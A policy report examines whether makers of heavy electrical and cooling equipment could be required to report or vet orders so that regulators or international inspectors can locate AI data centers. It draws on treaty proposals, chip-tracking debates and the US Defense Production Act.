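# Reporting and know-your-customer duties for suppliers of heavy electrical equipment to AI data centers

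## What an AI data center buys and what its suppliers know

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses many thousands of computer chips for training and running AI models. A large site needs heavy electrical equipment (transformers, switchgear, generators and sometimes gas turbines) to supply power. It also needs a cooling plant, because the chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat. Relatively few firms make the largest of these items, and customers order them years before a site opens, so the makers learn early where much computing capacity may go. A government seeking information about large AI sites, or an international body checking an agreement about them, could try to use that knowledge.

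As of late 2026 no government appears to oblige equipment makers to report or vet orders for the purpose of finding AI sites. Governments do use four legal instruments for other goods, and each could carry over to transformers and turbines:

- An order report to a regulator is a notice from a seller to a public authority about every order of a stated kind or size. The seller passes on what it already has on file and need not investigate anyone.
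- A know-your-customer (KYC) duty obliges the seller to establish who the buyer and the end user are, keep records, and act on warning signs. Most of the information stays with the seller until an official asks for it.
- Export licensing by end use requires a government's permission before certain goods go abroad. A control list names items that need a license because of what they are; a catch-all control reaches unlisted items when the exporter knows, or hears from its government, of a forbidden use or user. Neither touches a sale inside the country.
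- A declaration to an international body comes from a government, which tells the body what the parties to an agreement have promised to disclose. To declare equipment orders, the government first needs some way to learn of them from its own suppliers.

The information any of these duties could yield depends on what a seller knows about the buyer and the site, and when the seller learns it.

### From the grid to the chips, and out again as heat

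Power from the public grid usually reaches a large site at more than 100,000 volts. In the site's substation, it passes through high-voltage switchgear (the breakers and switches that cut off faulty equipment) and then a high-voltage transformer, which steps it down to medium voltage. Hitachi Energy is the world's biggest transformer maker, according to S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). Its competitors include Siemens Energy and GE Vernova, the turbine and grid-equipment company that General Electric spun off in 2024.

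*Beyond compute*, by Zegeye, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) for the consultancy McKinsey, lists the smaller equipment that carries the power from there. Medium-voltage switchgear splits the supply among the buildings. More transformers bring it down to low voltage, and low-voltage switchgear and power distribution units carry it to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Schneider Electric, ABB, Eaton and Siemens all sell in this market.

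When the grid fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carries the load on batteries for the seconds or minutes before the generators start. The generators, mostly diesel, can then run for hours or days. Area Development's *From Silicon to Server* (2025) lists Schneider, Eaton, ABB, Toshiba and Mitsubishi Electric among the UPS makers. It names Cummins, Caterpillar and Rolls-Royce as the three largest suppliers of the generators, which are each about the size of a shipping container and rated at 2.5 MW or more.

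Some developers put a power plant on the site because the grid connection will come too late or not at all. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make the large gas turbines. At an investor conference in March 2026, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, described two smaller classes that the company sells to data centers: converted aircraft engines of 30 to 60 MW, and older industrial designs of 60 to 100 MW (GE Vernova, 2026). He said customers were also installing even smaller engines to get started, and planned to keep them as backup once the large turbines were running.

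An AI data center that generates its own power still has to buy from the equipment makers. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*, published in November 2026, lists 220 components that frontier AI data centers need, 113 on the grid side and 107 on the site itself. It also finds that interim plants and some permanent off-grid designs use many of the same components as grid-connected ones, especially for generation.

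The last stage is cooling. In the densest halls, coolant distribution units pump liquid through cold plates fixed to the chips and transfer its heat to the building's water. Chillers, cooling towers or dry coolers then release the heat outdoors. Carrier, Trane, Johnson Controls and Daikin make large chillers, and makers of coolant distribution units include Vertiv and Schneider.

A seller may learn more about a data center's computing from its cooling orders than from its transformer orders. Zegeye and colleagues estimate that air cooling struggles above about 50 kW per rack. They put racks for training AI models at up to 100 kW, and most racks that only run finished models at 20 to 40 kW. A very large order for liquid cooling therefore points to dense modern chips. It doesn't prove AI training, since scientific supercomputers also need liquid cooling and operators now run finished models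 on dense racks too.

### A site of 100 MW

Suppose an AI data center draws 100 MW, of which 80 MW reaches the computers and 20 MW goes to cooling, losses and everything else. Transformers are rated in megavolt-amperes (MVA). The MVA figure is slightly higher than the megawatt figure because the equipment must also carry some current that does no useful work. The ratio of megawatts to MVA is the power factor, assumed here to be 0.95.

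| Item | Quantity for the site | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer capacity | About 105 MVA | 100 MW ÷ 0.95 |
| High-voltage transformers | Three of 60 MVA | If one fails, two still carry 120 MVA |
| Backup generators | Forty of 2.5 MW, before spares | 100 MW ÷ 2.5 MW |
| Heat from the computers | About 22,700 tons of refrigeration | 80,000 kW ÷ 3.517 kW per ton |
| Chillers | Twelve of 2,000 tons, before spares | 22,700 ÷ 2,000 = 11.4 |
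| Racks | About 800 | 80 MW at 100 kW each |
| Computing capacity | Very roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents | 80 MW at 0.8 to 1 kW each |

The chiller count is the least certain of the equipment figures. In a cool climate, dry coolers can remove much of the heat if the liquid cooling tolerates warm water, so the operator buys fewer chillers.

The H100, the unit used in the last row, is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and few new data centers built in 2026 would be filled with it. A chip from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation needs close to 2 kW, including its share of the rack's power, and does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100 at the same numerical precision. The same 80 MW therefore powers about 40,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Because newer chips do more computing per watt, an estimate of computing capacity based on equipment orders goes out of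 date even when the megawatts are right.

The wording of a threshold would also determine whether a reporting rule covers the site's transformers. A duty to report every transformer of 50 MVA or more would cover all three units. It would miss six units of 25 MVA, any five of which could supply the site, unless the rule added up all the orders for one address. A threshold based on price would have to be low. Strazik put the substation equipment that his company can supply at $200 million to $300 million per gigawatt, or $20 million to $30 million for a site of this size, which is small compared with the price of the chips.

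### The life of an order

In late 2026, buyers of some large gas turbines faced waits of more than five years, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. Estimates at the time for the largest transformers ranged from just over two years, in Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*, to four years, a figure that Daemers (2026) takes from the International Energy Agency in *Europe's Power Grid Challenge*. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* and others quote an average transformer wait of 128 weeks as current, but that figure comes from a survey of the second quarter of 2025, according to Power Magazine.

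A buyer facing a queue like this has to commit before much about the project is settled. The best public account of what the seller learns in the meantime is about gas turbines.

A turbine purchase begins with a slot reservation, a payment that holds a place in the factory's schedule. Strazik said GE Vernova's customers often put down 20 to 25 percent of the turbine's price. Root's *GE Vernova Is Getting Cash Today for Deliveries in 2030* describes a reservation from February 2026, in which Maxim Power, a Canadian electricity producer, paid a nonrefundable deposit for one turbine of a named model, with its generator, and left the price to be settled later. The maker therefore knows who is paying, which model they want (and so its power rating) and roughly when it will be delivered. It may not know where the turbine will go, because, according to Strazik, data center customers had not necessarily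 chosen a site.

GE Vernova counts a reservation as an order only once the customer has picked a site and begun work with an EPC (engineering, procurement and construction) contractor. By one estimate, this usually takes 6 to 18 months, and the gap is lengthening. The gap matters for a reporting duty because data centers accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the company's booked gas backlog in March 2026 but about a third of its reservations. If suppliers had to report at the order stage, a regulator would get a definite site but would miss much of the demand from data centers for a year or so. If they had to report at the reservation stage, the regulator would learn who is paying but get little information that would help an inspector find the site.

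Once an order is firm, a supplier can know where the equipment is going well before shipping it. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* reports a contract, connected with the Japanese investor SoftBank, for just under 8 GW at a single site in Ohio. GE Vernova knew the site and the EPC contractor, Kiewit, and had collected more than half the price by December 2026. It did not expect shipments to grow much before 2028.

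A supplier that knows the site may still not know who will use the power. According to *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed the agreement to supply Microsoft with power from them. A KYC check at the time of the order would have identified the buyer as an oil company. Even a thorough check could not have recorded Microsoft as a committed customer, because Microsoft had not yet committed.

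The steps after the order are the factory test, delivery, commissioning (the first start-up on site) and service. A transformer order goes through much the same steps, but the maker builds each large unit to the voltage and impedance of a particular connection, so it has to know the electrical details before it starts work.

| Step | What the supplier usually knows | What it may still not know |
|---|---|---|
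| Slot reservation | Model or rating, delivery year, who paid the deposit | Address, contractor, fuel |
| Purchase order | Exact rating and voltage, address, price, delivery date, buyer of record (the party named on the order) | The end user, if a contractor or power company is buying |
| Factory test | Serial number, measured performance, which engineers attend for the buyer | Whether the unit will go where the order says |
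| Delivery | Destination and date, if the seller arranges transport | What the buildings will hold |
| Commissioning | Date of first power, layout of the substation or plant | Which chips the site has, and who owns them |
| Service | Running hours, load and faults, if the buyer takes a service contract | Whose models the chips train or run |

Equipment can be delivered long before it is commissioned. Strazik told investors that turbines reach customers in about three years but cannot enter service for about five, so a delivery notice could come about two years before the first computing.

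The maker of a transformer or turbine never needs to learn which chips the site will hold or whose models they will run. The closest to an exception is a supplier that helps design the site's power system. GE Vernova has been working with the hyperscalers, the companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon that run the largest data centers, on how they want to operate their sites, because its turbines have to follow the load. Large training runs make power demand swing sharply as thousands of chips start and stop together. An engineer who sizes equipment for those swings could make a fair guess at their cause but would not know it for certain.

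Not every reservation becomes a site, either. Analysts cited by The Next Web suspect that buyers book capacity with several makers at once, which would inflate the order books. Nonrefundable deposits presumably discourage this but don't end it. Orders also arrive unevenly. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*, reported a slowdown in the company's turbine orders and reservations in October 2026, but by December Strazik was forecasting 15 to 20 GW of new gas contracts for the quarter, more than he had expected earlier. Large customers may also stop buying site by site. In Mint's *Power equipment makers struggle to keep pace with India's data centre boom*, Hitachi Energy's chief for India and South Asia said that the growth of large facilities calls for buying by program instead of by project. Under such a contract, a seller could build dozens of transformers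 for a known customer before learning where most of them would go.

### The other buyers

Hospitals, smelters, chip plants and electric utilities buy the same equipment. A hospital needs backup generators and chillers, an aluminum smelter can draw several times the power of the 100 MW site, and a chip plant needs clean power and heavy cooling. When Schneider opened a plant in Texas to serve the AI boom, an executive quoted by Area Development listed semiconductor, electric-vehicle, healthcare and telecommunications companies among its customers. Utilities are the hardest to tell apart from AI developers on paper. Dominion Energy's Bushy Park power station in South Carolina generates 52 MW with a single GE Vernova turbine (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*), so two such turbines would roughly supply the hypothetical data center.

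Data centers are a minority of the trade even where it is booming. According to Mint, they made up a fifth of ABB India's outstanding orders in September 2026 and 14 percent of Cummins India's revenue in the last fiscal year. A duty to report every large order would therefore mostly produce reports about hospitals, factories and grid projects, and the regulator would need to know the end use as well as the rating to pick out the data centers. Even a truthful entry for end use can mislead. GE Vernova's 10 to 15 percent counted only turbines going directly to data centers, so it left out turbines that utilities buy to serve new AI campuses.

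Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, estimated that imports would make up 80 percent of the US supply of power transformers in 2025. A US reporting duty that covered only domestic factories would miss most of these transformers, so it would have to cover importers or buyers. RAND recommends "reasonable reporting and mapping requirements" for key electrical equipment, but its concern is where the equipment comes from and whether a foreign supplier could fail. A regulator looking for AI sites would need the records to include each unit's delivery address.

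## Proposals to use equipment suppliers to find AI data centers

The idea of using sellers to find AI developers began with the companies that rent out computing power. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to establish who their customers are, much as banks already must. Above a threshold of computing power, the companies would have to keep records and report high-risk customers.

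A cloud company can carry out know-your-customer checks fairly easily because it meters each customer's computing. It can also cut the customer off at any time, which Egan and Heim counted as an advantage over controls on chip sales. A transformer maker usually knows the site's address but not which chips will be used there, and it has little means of stopping the customer once the transformer is running.

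*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, steering new chips into monitored sites, and finding undeclared capacity. It lists KYC for cloud providers under the first task. A KYC duty on equipment makers would mainly help with the third, by using transformer orders to find undeclared sites.

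### Suppliers as a supplementary source

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND working paper that Heim co-wrote, describes six "layers" of checks that states could use to verify each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Each layer could in principle catch violations without the others. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors for such things as power draw. The other three depend on people and consist of whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence.

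Baker and colleagues discuss data center suppliers outside the six layers, in a two-sentence entry on a list of 15 supplementary mechanisms. They say suppliers' public statements and privately disclosed documents could help reveal hidden AI data centers, since such sites contain many specialized components besides chips. The entry does not mention transformers or turbines, and it does not specify what size of order suppliers would have to report, who would receive the reports, or the penalty for failing to report.

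The paper calls a mechanism supplementary if it cannot complete any of the necessary checks, or if a determined state could clearly get around it even when inspectors run it well. Supplier documents probably meet both conditions, because a delivery address doesn't show how the chips are used and a state can order through a company that attracts no suspicion.

Even a weak mechanism can make cheating harder, though. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites. The state may then need one of the few contractors experienced in such work, whose employees could reveal the project. Naming a false end user on a transformer order creates a similar risk, because the manufacturer's sales staff and engineers may notice inconsistencies in the order. Baker and colleagues count supplier staff among potential whistleblowers, and whistleblower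 programs are one of their six layers.

They would account for computing power and not for electricity, because electricity has many other uses and accounting for it would intrude on far more people. The same objection applies to transformers.

### What the draft treaty asks of sellers

The most detailed treaty text also concentrates on chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards AI far smarter than people as a threat to human survival. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored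 facility. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters with a new international body, giving their location, type and quantity, and would update the register at least every 90 days.

The treaty's rules on sales and transfers, in Article VI, cover only chips and chipmaking equipment, so they put no duty on the makers of chillers and transformers. Its definition of "AI hardware" does include power supplies and cooling equipment, but the definition begins with "all computer hardware", so "power supplies" more likely means the units inside a server than the transformer outside the building.

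Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, governments would collect several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei, from distributors, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They would compare these records with the clusters that owners had declared, and international inspectors would check samples. Scher and colleagues reason that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

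The paper proposes using electricity consumption to find data centers. Inspectors would visit sites with unusually high power use, and might visit every aluminum smelter to make sure that nobody had secretly converted one into a data center. For international checks, the paper rates power monitoring as very useful for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more and gives it no rating for smaller ones. It rates chip sales records as very useful for clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents. It mentions hardware vendors and the technicians who install cooling systems only as people to interview.

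### Tracking chips or tracking data centers

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue against looking for data center buildings at all. They would instead track AI chips from the factory onward, because they expect the cheater to be a government with ample money and skill.

Scher and Thiergart point mainly to distributed training, in which chips at several sites work on one model. A country that wanted 100,000 H100s could put 5,000 at each of 20 sites. Each site would need about 6 MW, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. A government might also not need to build a new power supply. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 MW, and note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to generate tens of megawatts or more.

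More efficient chips would reduce these sites' power demand further. At the cited rate of improvement, 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, a 6 MW site would need only about 2.3 MW in two years. With Blackwell chips, at close to 2 kW each, the same site would need about 4 MW.

It is less certain how well training would work across 20 hidden sites. The paper suggests that a government would accept a 30 percent cost increase, but that figure is an illustration, not a measurement. Its best evidence at large scale is Gemini Ultra, which Google trained across several data centers. Google connected blocks of 4,096 chips with its own fast network, so the example supports training across a few well-connected sites better than across 20 secret ones.

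Scher and Thiergart also object that a search for data centers would catch too many that aren't used for AI. They use a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power went to work other than AI. Inspectors would have to ask for access to sites such as those housing classified government networks just to check for AI chips. The chip industry is much easier to watch because fewer than 20 factories can make AI chips.

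These problems all apply to equipment orders, but how serious they are depends on the training limit that inspectors are trying to enforce. In the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, outright bans start at thresholds from 10^24 FLOP, in the MIRI treaty, to 10^27 FLOP, in two others. The times below scale up MIRI's estimate for 16 H100s and ignore any efficiency lost by spreading out the work.

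| Training limit | 5,000 H100s at one site (6 MW) | 100,000 H100s at one site or 20 (120 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.3 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 days | 1.2 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 6.4 years | About 4 months |

A cheater could break the MIRI limit without distributed training. A single 6 MW site would exceed it in less than three days and would need only about 6.3 MVA of transformers. A reporting threshold of 50 MVA per unit would not cover that purchase, and neither would a threshold of 5 MVA if the buyer ordered three 2.5 MVA units.

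Order reporting is more likely to work with a limit of 10^27. A government trying to exceed that limit quickly would need something like 100,000 H100s. A single site of that size would need about 126 MVA of transformer capacity, which a reporting rule could catch. If the government split the chips among 20 sites, the transformers would fall below a threshold set for each unit or each address. A rule that added up all of one buyer's orders would still catch them, unless each site had a different buyer of record. A government willing to take a year would be harder to catch, because about seven 6 MW sites could reach 10^27 in that time.

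Whatever the reporting threshold, order reports cannot reveal a data center that was built without new orders. A government that puts chips into an existing data center, or a converted smelter with its substation intact, may not buy any large transformers. A national law would also send the reports to the national government, which may be the treaty party hiding the site. The reports would help foreign inspectors only if the equipment came from a supplier in another country, or if the treaty gave them access to the records.

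These objections are much weaker when applied to a private company under domestic law. The company has no reason to pay extra for 20 small sites unless it is evading a rule, and the government receiving the reports is not helping it do so. Scher and Thiergart concede that a focus on data centers may be enough for domestic regulation. They also want large computing providers to report the locations of their AI data centers to regulators. Regulators could then check those declarations against supplier reports, which might arrive years earlier.

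Chip tracking also has gaps. Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips "if they have the chips to begin with", so their plan depends on knowing where the chips went. Nobody outside the trade knows this for many existing chips. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, expect further work to trace many of the rest and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

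Combining equipment records with chip sales records could help investigators match an owner to a site. A chip's sales record may identify the owner without showing where the chip is, while a transformer's record usually gives an address but may conceal the end user. Chips already running in secret already have power, so a duty that covered only future equipment orders would come too late for them. The rule would also have to require records of past sales, as MIRI's proposal does for chips.

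Orders for cooling equipment might help narrow the search for AI data centers. Scher and Thiergart doubted this in 2024 because some H100s are air-cooled and a state could disguise the rest. A large order for liquid cooling is now a better sign of modern chips, but a site full of smuggled, air-cooled H100s would not need one.

### Eight proposals and no category for equipment orders

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements, including the three discussed above, and recorded which proposals contain each policy. They merged similar policies and left out proposals without detailed enforcement measures. The counts below come from their tables, but the likely source of the information is an inference.

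| Policy | Proposals that include it | Likely source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip locations | 7 of 8 | Chip owners |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 of 8 | Chip makers |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 of 8 | Governments' own satellites |
| Monitoring of power consumption | 5 of 8 | Electric utilities |
| Whistleblower protections | 5 of 8 | Employees |
| Financial intelligence | 2 of 8 | Banks and company accounts |
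| KYC for computing providers | 2 of 8 | Cloud companies |
| Reporting of equipment orders | No such category | Makers of transformers, turbines and cooling plant |

Koopmanschap and Barten list sales records, along with building permits and company documents, as a way to find hidden sites, but don't specify whose sales they mean. Their tables also have no row for the supplier documents that Baker and colleagues mention, although that paper is one of the eight they cover. An idea without a row may therefore have been mentioned before, but too briefly to be included.

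The authors conclude that the eight proposals concentrate on monitored sites and pay less attention to finding hidden ones, the task they consider most likely to fail. As algorithms improve, a violation takes fewer chips, and smaller sites are harder to find. Equipment orders could provide more leads, but like the other methods, they become less useful as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten think that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW, are mostly detectable if nobody conceals them. Below that size, a site's transformers and chillers look much like those of any other commercial building.

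Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal and commercial barriers, which would be the first obstacles to a reporting duty. For instance, a manufacturer may have promised to keep a customer's order confidential, and someone would have to pay for the reporting. Their survey covers treaty proposals, not legislation, but no bill, official text or think-tank paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to contain a draft rule for AI sites that specifies the size of order to report, the firms that must report it, the agency that receives the report and the penalty for failing to report.

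## Compulsory US surveys of transformer makers and AI cluster owners

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act already lets the US Commerce Department require companies to report information about their business. The department used this power to survey the transformer industry in 2020, and in 2024 it proposed using it to collect regular reports from the owners of the largest AI computing clusters. Neither case involved equipment orders for AI sites, but together they indicate how far the existing law could extend.

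### What section 705 allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry toward military needs. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts still in force. Title I lets the president make companies put government contracts ahead of other work. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains the general provisions, including section 705.

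The Commerce Department's *Industrial Base Surveys-Data Collections* (2019) says the government may "require such reports and the keeping of such records" as it needs, and may inspect books and premises. Any person or company can receive a demand, including importers and EPC contractors as well as factory owners. The information must help the government administer or enforce the Act. That includes studying whether American industry can support the national defense, which is the purpose the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the Commerce office in charge, gives for its surveys.

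Before sending a survey, the bureau must define its scope and confirm that no other agency already has adequate data. Recipients must answer the survey. The bureau still uses this power regularly. Newsroom America reported that in November 2026 the bureau and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers involved in 3D printing.

Anyone who willfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine alone would hardly deter a company selling $20 million or more of substation equipment to a single site, so compliance depends mainly on the threat of prosecution or a court order.

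### An expiry date that keeps moving

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire, and section 705 is not among them.

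After the 2025 lapse, Congress renewed the Act until January 30, 2026. It then extended the Act to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft for a stopgap spending law, proposed extending it again to December 11. President Trump signed the stopgap on September 2, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The signed law seems to have kept this extension, since the Energy Department was still announcing projects under the Act in October. In early December, Congress had not agreed on what would follow the stopgap, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

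A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. The bill would also limit the Title I powers to declared emergencies. The new information-gathering described in the Congressional Research Service summary concerns matters such as agencies' own plans for using the Act, so it would not give the government more access to companies' order books.

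It is unclear whether companies would still have to answer a survey if the Act lapsed again. Section 705 says the president may demand information while the Act is in effect and for two years afterward, but the clause that ends the Act also covers section 705. A company that didn't want to answer could use this conflict to challenge the survey in court.

### The 2020 investigation of transformer imports

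Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, once the Commerce Department has investigated them. It gives the department little power to compel answers from companies, so the department relies on section 705 of the Defense Production Act for that.

In May 2020, Trump issued an emergency order on foreign equipment for the power grid, and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross opened a section 232 investigation into transformers and their parts. The investigation centered on the special steel used in transformer cores. AK Steel, which Cleveland-Cliffs had just bought, was the only American company still making this steel. Tariffs covered the raw steel but not the cut sheets and finished cores, so transformer makers could avoid them by having the steel cut and assembled into cores in Canada or Mexico.

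The department sent companies a compulsory questionnaire about their production, capacity, trade, employment and finances. It kept individual answers confidential, and the public version of its report leaves company figures blank.

The department finished in October 2020, just over five months after it began, and found that imports threatened national security. American buyers obtained roughly 750 large power transformers in 2019, about 82 percent of them from abroad, while domestic factories ran at around 40 percent of capacity. Trump imposed no tariffs in response. Instead, Mexico agreed that November to monitor its exports of transformer cores and core parts made with steel from outside North America. The Commerce Department did not publish the report until 2021.

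The investigation is a good precedent for making this industry report quickly, but a weaker one for finding AI sites. The department wanted to know whether American factories could supply the grid, so it needed totals. A survey to locate data centers would have to collect a delivery address for each unit, and the government would have to use the individual answers. In the instructions for one of its surveys, the Bureau of Industry and Security told companies that it wanted their forecasts only "for aggregate, statistical purposes".

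### Reports from the owners of AI clusters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act in a new way by directing the Commerce Department to collect continuing reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models and from anyone who owned or acquired a very large computing cluster. The department ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September.

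| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | Training with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training with more than 10^26 operations |
| Cluster threshold | 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with network links above 100 gigabits per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, with links above 300 gigabits per second |
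| Information on clusters | Existence, location and total computing power | Notice of the cluster, then answers to the bureau's questions |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" for model developers, left to the department for clusters | Every quarter, including activity planned for the next six months |

The proposed rule would have required companies to file by the 15th of January, April, July and October. The bureau would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. After reporting once, a company would have had to file for the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report.

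The cluster threshold corresponds to roughly the 100 MW site described earlier. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training, so it takes about 100,000 of them to reach 10^20. At 8-bit precision the chip runs twice as fast, so 50,000 would be enough. The order did not say which precision to use, so the threshold could mean a site of about 120 MW or one of about 60 MW. Newer chips reach it with even less power. A duty based on transformers would at least avoid this problem, since a transformer's rating doesn't change with the chips.

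The two duties would also differ greatly in volume. The department expected no more than 15 companies to meet its AI thresholds. A duty to report every large power transformer would have produced around 750 entries in 2019, nearly all for utilities and factories.

Opponents argued that the rule stretched an Act that Congress had written to help the government obtain goods for defense, not to supervise a new technology that companies were mostly developing for commercial customers. It was also not obvious that safety-test results had much to do with industrial capacity. The department replied, in effect, that the armed forces would depend on these models, so the government had to know how many American companies could build them and whether the models were reliable.

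The wording of section 705 favored the department, since the section mentions reports and records and does not say that a company can be asked only once. The opponents had the stronger argument about purpose, at least for the safety tests. Cluster reports were easier to defend, because the country's computing capacity is a fairly ordinary fact about its industrial base. The dispute never reached a judgment. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the department did not finish the rule. It would have added a section 702.7 to the survey regulations, but the July 2026 text of the electronic Code of Federal Regulations stops at 702.6.

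Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have relied on owners to report themselves. The bureau would have needed another way to find owners who didn't, and a list of transformer deliveries is one possibility.

### Could section 705 cover equipment orders for AI sites?

A single survey of transformer orders would probably be lawful. The bureau could ask every maker and importer to list its orders since the start of 2024, with the rating, delivery date, delivery address, buyer of record and final customer if known. It could ask for all units above, say, 10 MVA, plus smaller units whose combined rating at one address exceeds that.

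The defense purpose is easier to show for transformers than it was for AI models. The Act's definition of national defense includes energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. A presidential determination now describes grid infrastructure, including transformers, as "essential to the national defense", according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The Energy Department has used that determination to support up to $50 million for a transmission project in Virginia and West Virginia. Because the government is spending Title III money on the grid, it has a clear reason to ask who is buying transformers and how many are going to data centers instead of utilities, though the bureau would have more trouble explaining why it needs each address.

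Grabow (2026) criticizes that broad reading in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, objecting to an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". His complaint is about subsidies, but it applies equally to surveys because both depend on what counts as defense.

Repeating the survey every year would come close to a standing duty to report. Buyers of the largest transformers wait more than two years for delivery, so an annual survey would catch nearly all of these units between order and delivery, and continuous reporting would add little for them except speed. Equipment with shorter lead times, such as many chillers and small generators, could be ordered and delivered between surveys, so the bureau could miss it unless it also asked about past deliveries. The bureau would need approval from the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction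 Act, a step that caused problems for a 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners. The approval lasts at most three years.

The legal basis for a standing duty to report each order as it comes in is more doubtful. The department itself proposed a new regulation for quarterly AI reports instead of relying on its existing survey rules. Another precedent is the permanent duty on American arms exporters to report each year, by a set deadline, on offset agreements worth more than $5 million. (An offset is a side deal, such as a promise to buy parts from the customer's country.) The Commerce Department runs this reporting under the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote a separate section of the Act for it. A court could take that as a sign that section 705 was not meant to support permanent reporting by itself. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, courts also no longer have to defer to an agency's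 reading of an unclear law.

The strength of the government's case would depend mostly on its stated aim. It could reasonably justify even quarterly filings if it wanted order reports to manage the transformer shortage. Using the reports to find AI developers for a safety regulator would draw the objection raised against the 2024 rule, and this time the government would be asking companies that have nothing to do with AI. Chillers would be harder to justify because they also cool offices and hospitals, and they are not among the grid components that Roll Call quotes from the determination. To justify a chiller survey, the government would more or less have to argue that AI computing is itself a defense matter.

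Several other parts of the idea would require Congress to pass a new law. Section 705 lets the government make a seller keep records and hand over what it knows, but doesn't clearly let it make the seller investigate or refuse a buyer, so a full KYC duty for domestic sales falls outside the section. The section restricts disclosure of confidential answers, and sending them to an international inspectorate would need a stronger legal basis than a presidential finding that secrecy harms the national defense. A new law could also set fines in proportion to the order. Its permanence alone would justify it, because a transformer ordered today may not arrive until well after the Act's next few expiry dates.

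### Comparable powers in the EU and the UK

European governments have similar powers, though none seems designed for this purpose. The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act lets the European Commission ask companies about their production and stocks of critical goods, but only after member states have declared an emergency. EU energy-efficiency rules are closer to the subject. They require operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy performance every year, but an operator hiding a site would not file. In Britain, the Statistics of Trade Act 1947 lets the government compel businesses to answer surveys for economic statistics and restricts what it can do with individual answers. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers demand information for reviewing purchases of companies and other assets. A British order register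 for AI sites would therefore probably need its own legislation.

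## The 2024 US survey of cryptocurrency miners and its lessons on confidentiality and cost

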